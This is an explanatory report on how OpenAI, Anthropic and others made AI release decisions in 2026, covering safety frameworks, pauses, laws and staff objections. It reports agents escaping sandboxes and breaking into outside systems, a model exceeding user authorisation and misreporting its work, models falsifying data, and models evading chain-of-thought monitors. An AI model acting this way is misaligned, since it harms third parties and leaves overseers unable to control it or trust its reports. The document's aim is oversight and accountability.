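In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, used the same definition as in 2025 and concluded that Astra was Critical. It described the protections such a model needed and judged Astra's sufficient for release.

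OpenAI seems to have settled its requirements for a Critical model at about the same time as it decided that its own model met them. The safeguards may still have been good, but a company can more easily meet a standard it writes after finishing a model than one it wrote earlier, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare this one with.

The rules for inconclusive tests are looser. The advisory group weighs all the evidence and may conclude that the model is not dangerous if the automated tests stay below the warning scores. The 2025 text did not clearly require OpenAI to act on the possibility of danger alone, but the company did so with Astra, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed.

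OpenAI has since added reviews at earlier stages. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, mentions a "blocking" test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) before employees can use a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even to continue some kinds of training. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

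Earlier reviews make sense because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 framework has the Safety Advisory Group assess every release that the framework covers, but in November OpenAI wrote only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. It is unclear whether OpenAI had changed its policy or just worded it loosely. Its *Safety* news page listed no new framework from 7 October to 9 November.

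### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than before. Its experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release.

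They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders who own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. Both normally hear about a Risk Report after it is approved. Anthropic does not hold new models back until the next report, but it publishes a separate risk analysis for any release that is significantly more capable than earlier models.

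Until February 2026, Anthropic's written rules were stricter, tying each level of dangerous ability to a set of required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but it turned some of the hardest future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

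Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

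Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests could not establish that they were dangerous either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company says that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases, but that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and rivals to do the same.

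The argument about rivals is reasonable, but it depends on what they would do during a pause. A rival might use the time to catch up, or might find it easier to slow down too. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it stops while others continue without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. Anthropic could also have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not stop, so this was a poor reason to abandon a promise that people had relied on.

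People disagree about how far anyone was entitled to rely on Anthropic's promise to pause. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and the word "implicitly" left it some room. Still, a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it faced that setback.

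### If a rival goes first

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one competitor with such a model lacks strong safety measures.

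Anthropic may also justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to what other developers have already created. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, and the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The policy requires their approval of a report only in this case. The requirement is sensible because the marginal-risk argument is so convenient for the company making it.

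OpenAI has a similar clause. It may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even when OpenAI doesn't use this clause, its advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

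Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework that also uses thresholds. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a threshold needs a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is acceptably safe) before external release. In the February 2025 version, Google assigned a corporate governance body to judge safety cases and warned that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

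There is a good argument for such clauses, since refusing to help with a weapon protects few people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. But if four companies have each released an unguarded model, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, although together they created the whole danger. Staying slightly more careful than the least careful company is also a weak standard if that company is very careless. And each company has to judge its rivals' safeguards mostly from outside, when it would benefit from finding them poor.

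### Staff who disagree

OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, has more than one person who can receive them, promises protection from retaliation to those who report, and updates its board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

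At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full Risk Report. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some of the material is sensitive. This explanation is plausible, but the change means fewer people can notice a mistake in the most sensitive parts.

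These channels mainly deal with broken rules. A tester may instead think that the leadership followed every rule but reached the wrong conclusion. NASA's formal dissent procedure covers this kind of disagreement. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is staff criticism of the draft Risk Report. The two people who decide must receive this criticism, and they pass it on to the board and the trust with their decision. But the policy gives critics no right to appeal before a model is released.

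Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a developer may not retaliate against employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may have to rely on more general law. In the European Union, the general rules protecting whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

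### Inspectors without a veto

Most outsiders who test a model before its release need the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute in Britain and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies. They can warn a developer or publish what they find, but they cannot forbid a release. The federal review that OpenAI and Anthropic go through is voluntary, and Axios reported in August that its details were not public. OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether a release warrants testing by private firms.

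In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

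Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

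This gives evaluators much better access than testers get in a few days with a finished model. An evaluator who sees the training data may find a fault that nobody thought to test for. But the published terms include access and reports, not a right to stop a release, and OpenAI chose the evaluators.

Anthropic's policy has stronger rules on independence. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. However, Anthropic has to commission a full review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

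OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and a court could not enforce it. A bad audit might embarrass a company into delaying a release, but the company would still make the decision.

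### Which laws can stop a release?

California's act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state does not approve models beforehand, so a company that publishes the required documents can release a model that state officials consider dangerous.

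The duty to follow a published framework could still have considerable force, because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. But the promises it covers depend on which document the company offers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May for California's act and the European Union's code of practice, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to model serious risks before release, and says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company might be harder to sue for breaking a promise that appeared only in its voluntary document.

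New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which follows California's act more closely, appears to have dropped that prohibition.

The European Union has the strongest power over releases. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no European official has to approve a model in advance, so the Commission would usually act after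 a release. A recall works reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but does little about one that people have already downloaded.

### The end of 2026

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. Even a win for the state would come after the incidents, but the risk of another lawsuit could make a company's leaders more careful about the next release.

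Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause was voluntary and came after the company had dropped its pledge to pause, which is evidence that it would still consider pausing without one. The policy had always allowed voluntary pauses, but a company can end one whenever it likes.

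Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. So far, American law has relied almost entirely on developers to do this voluntarily.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards, including limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level of ability. If every company followed the same standards, the careful ones would not fall behind. OpenAI said that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending work on its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable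 standards.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence left open who would enforce them and what role governments might play. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures as a start but calculated them on internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

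## What have AI developers done when tests or testers raised doubts?

American law leaves most release decisions to the companies that build AI models, so their past responses to bad test results and testers' objections are the best evidence of how they decide. OpenAI has the longest public record of such cases. Most accounts come from either the company or anonymous sources, and the two seldom address the same points.

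### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date before the safety tests began, and that staff had to fit tests for catastrophic dangers into about a week. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required those tests, was five months old at the launch.

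The newspaper's sources spoke anonymously. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took a week and thought that was enough time to complete them, but said the company was rethinking how it worked.

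OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, three months after the launch. It rated the model's risk as low in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy, and medium in persuasion, levels at which OpenAI's rules allowed a launch. Much more capable models have followed, and nobody has shown that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic ability in this one. The launch was probably safe by the company's own standard, but the staff were complaining about the procedure, and their complaint holds whatever the tests found. If the tests had found something serious on the sixth day, OpenAI's leaders would have had to cancel an event they had already arranged. Because the card came out so late, outsiders can't check how much of the evidence those leaders had on 13 May.

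### The update that felt "off"

A year later, OpenAI overruled some of its testers and then published its reasons. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage angry or impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, describes the evidence it had before the launch. Results on the standard tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before a launch, thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

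The testers were worried about the model's tone and style but had not specifically identified flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI relied on its good test results over the testers' vague concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Three days after the rollout, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial's results were also less independent than they appeared. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the trial may have recorded the flattery as an improvement.

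OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models earlier. Under such a rule, testers can stop a launch without quantifying their concerns. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about cold O-rings when Marshall's managers asked him to. The risk is that testers will also block harmless changes they dislike. OpenAI accepted that risk after a mistake it could largely undo because the model ran on its own computers.

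On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, to allow more safety tests. The release had been planned for the following week. Altman wrote that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". Chinese companies were already releasing strong open models, so waiting had a commercial cost.

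Before the release on 5 August, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious downloader might, and concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold. Altman had not named any failed test when he announced the delay, and the public record does not show whether he was responding to a specific doubt or simply buying time. Either way, a few weeks of delay mattered little compared with a mistake that nobody could undo.

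### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The company used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but a separate doubt about it soon arose.

Over a few days in early August, OpenAI's tests showed a large jump in Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network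 access. It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The reasons for the various pauses are easy to confuse. When OpenAI publicized the training pause on 18 August, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. Axios took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. But on 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. Altman may have been thinking of other models, since he told the newsletter writer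 Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Astra may also have improved in the meantime. OpenAI didn't explain the difference in its announcements.

By 1 September, the company had much better evidence of what Astra could do. Its experts had asked the model to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, giving it a goal and the target's source code but no hints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded against both. It first broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts made it try again on the official release, and it succeeded within another 12 hours.

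Irregular, an outside security company, got a slightly less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this result to argue for the lower rating, because its definition of Critical refers to hardened targets. To its credit, it chose the rating that required stronger safeguards.

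OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards were good enough. On a set of requests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. This is a big improvement, but the company could not rely on refusals alone because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs separate software to detect and block misuse, so the true risk could be much lower.

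Astra also had to behave well when nobody was trying to misuse it. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited number of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT customers access within days. It reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. These restrictions let the company go ahead without settling every argument about the danger, as Mishin's conditions had done for the launch of the second Soyuz.

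OpenAI was under clear commercial pressure. It had built Astra with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. No published document shows that this pressure affected the launch date.

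It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated was to decide after the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. But in its announcements on 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI attributed every conclusion to "we" and did not say what the group recommended or whether any member disagreed.

### A model that was harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra without resolving one of its own doubts about the model. Before answering, a model like Astra writes out its reasoning in a "chain of thought", and OpenAI uses other models to monitor this text for signs of deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning was often shorter than Sol's and left out more of the evidence that these monitors need.

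Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about the same length, Astra followed the rules 61 per cent of the time, Sol 16 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 less than 2 per cent. A model that can do this might also be able to keep a harmful plan out of its written reasoning.

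OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released Astra. Rocket engineers would have called this an unresolved failure. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chains of thought by grading them in training, and quite confident that a change in the model's architecture was not responsible, but it had no other explanation.

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Astra had evaded monitors mostly in tests where it was told to, and it seemed unable to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors could still recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. Most importantly, the alignment tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within safety and security limits, which made OpenAI "confident in still deploying this model".

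The last argument is the weakest, because developers need monitoring most when their alignment tests are wrong. A good score on those tests can make a failure seem less likely, but it can't replace the monitoring meant to catch one.

Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test the alignment of a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because the model often wrote that it was being tested and the group had little time. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI expanded the card's account of Astra's limitations and warned that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

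OpenAI reduced the danger by monitoring every external use of Astra that involved tools, at considerable cost, and stopping tasks that looked unauthorised. The monitors also look at the model's actions, so they do not depend entirely on its chain of thought. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour in training carried over to new situations. It put off explaining its approach.

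Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The system card also covers the institute's tests, so OpenAI probably knew about this when it released the model.

### Another escape and a cancelled launch

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training offline got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

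Eight days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking, tried to use outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave false accounts of what it had or had not done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and researchers had flagged the behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which relays the Journal's report.

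Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also keep going when it reaches a limit it should respect. Jain described this as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

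OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but gave up the launch because of the tests. The news came a day before the company's developer conference, where it usually presents new products. In May 2024, OpenAI had reportedly compressed its tests to fit a launch. Giving up this launch also fits the rule it announced after the flattery episode, that bad behaviour alone can block a release.

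Caution was probably also easier for OpenAI in September 2026. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so customers would still have a model to use if it cancelled the update. It had just reported one escape and was under scrutiny for others, and a deceptive new model would have been very hard to defend. These circumstances don't make the decision less sensible, but they make it weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival were ahead and its own product were out of date.

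The public evidence about GPT-6.1 consists mainly of Jain's remarks and press descriptions of the tests. They don't give the failure rates, the standard the model missed or the name of the person who cancelled the launch. "Didn't quite" suggests the model came close, while "more deceptive" suggests a more serious problem. Withholding the model was reasonable if the descriptions are accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly missed a strict standard or was a model no company would have released, and they will never see how it would have behaved in public.

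### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It had cut off the models' internet access and asked teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. Some escaped through software flaws and misconfigured services and reached the live internet. The company fixed these weaknesses before resuming, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also said it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

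OpenAI had therefore tried to reproduce the failure before resuming work, as NASA did with the broken fuel lines of Apollo 6. But outsiders had confirmed less about OpenAI's work than test firings had confirmed about NASA's. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

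OpenAI continued to restrict access to its most dangerous products. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to extend access to other approved security professionals over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The best argument for releasing a dangerous model to a few people is that withholding it from everyone would delay the repair of such flaws.

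OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the system card passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Jain had given poor communication about completed work as one of two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have a milder form of the same problem, or at least a related one.

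This can reasonably be defended, because an agent that fails to mention an obstacle usually does less harm than one that exceeds its authority, and GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the released GPT-6 Astra on tests for exceeding authority. But the quoted comparisons are with Astra, not the cancelled GPT-6.1, so they don't show how far OpenAI had fixed GPT-6.1's problems.

Monitoring had not recovered either. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its chain of thought, though monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. In September, OpenAI had promised to limit how far it would let monitoring decline. It evidently decided that GPT-6.2 had not reached that limit, but it published no figure, so nobody else can check. The blogger argues that equal alignment scores are a sign of losing ground, because the tests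 become more misleading as models become more capable. He may be right, but equal scores alone can't establish it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes considerable commercial pressure around the launch. Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its own debut until the next year. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-6.2 had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. These facts show that OpenAI had a strong motive to release something in November, but not that it lowered its standard to do so.

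### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic has tended to pause particular activities and limit releases. In June 2026, it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, and an executive told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative". In mid-August, just before OpenAI publicized its training pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

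On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The two statements are compatible, since a company can stop some training without stopping work on a whole model. But anyone who had heard only the first would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

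Anthropic went further on 30 November by pausing the general release of new advanced models. If its stock-market debut went ahead on the schedule Bloomberg described, it had new shareholders to answer to by then. Some of its earlier investors had reportedly wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI doom, though another told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that the warnings were credible. The pause is too recent to judge by its results, and its value will depend on what Anthropic requires of itself before ending it.

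Less is known about Meta. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, the broadcaster ETV Bharat reported. He said this while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the remark is weak evidence about the delay. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what Meta's tests had found and what it changed before going ahead.

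### How staff objected

The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update in 2025 objected internally but were overruled. The researchers who flagged GPT-6.1's behaviour in 2026 also objected internally and apparently succeeded. The researchers had test results on the behaviour that worried them, whereas the earlier testers had only an impression. Public scrutiny of OpenAI was also much greater by 2026. Either factor could explain the different outcomes, and the record does not include the company's internal arguments.

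Some people have resigned and explained why. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, left the week GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike was criticising OpenAI's priorities over several years, so his resignation supports the general complaint about haste but is not evidence about the GPT-4o tests.

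In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish people for warning the public about risks, and to let them raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline, but the signatories wanted to be able to raise concerns with people who did not depend on the company.

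Departures in 2026 are harder to interpret. By August, OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and two other people who had led safety or alignment work, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. Axios names them but doesn't report why they left. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, the threat of resignations influenced the company more than the resignations themselves, but this is an outsider's opinion.

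Reports of private worry are weaker evidence still. Dan Shipper, head of the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers felt "a lot of real concern internally" because the problems exposed by the Hugging Face break-in seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought. He was passing on what others believed. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations, which makes the claim more plausible but doesn't show what any researcher asked managers to do.

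By August 2026, the companies had signed a letter about "pacing" the frontier of AI. A manager who has publicly endorsed going more slowly will find it harder to dismiss an employee who asks for a delay. But the employee may still need someone outside the chain of command to take up a specific objection. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out rules for its first embedded outside assessors, including protocols for resolving disputes and for discussions with employees. A tester with doubts about the next model may therefore be able to raise them before its release with someone who does not work for OpenAI.

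## How far does the comparison between rocket launches and AI releases hold?

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned in the autumn of 2026. He had come to think that AI companies should work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

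OpenAI has traditionally used what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said this had worked well for chatbots but was no longer good enough for agents, which take actions in the world. Whether he is right depends largely on how much releasing a model resembles launching a rocket.

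### Who makes the comparison

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger decision to AI. Rehberger is worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads. In the passages Willison quotes, Rehberger argues that companies drop human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

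Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extended the argument to whole companies. They studied Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and identified four conditions that came before these disasters. Pressure to produce put the burden of proof on people who urged caution, people took past success as proof of safety, warnings did not reach those with authority, and regulators grew too close to the companies they regulated. They argue that all four conditions now apply to AI companies.

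They chose these cases partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that three disasters cannot show how often such conditions lead to disaster. NASA was also under great pressure before Apollo 8, which came home safely. They also concede that resignations and rewritten safety policies are to be expected both from companies that are learning and from companies that are getting careless. They suggest checking whether companies change their rules in response to safety information or to competitors. So far there are examples of both. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, while Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because its rivals might not stop.

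Another objection is that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA did in 1986. Several employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, though they admit that this is hard to verify. The loss of the shuttle Columbia gives them some support, because it happened after NASA had Challenger to learn from. At a NASA luncheon after the Columbia inquiry, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

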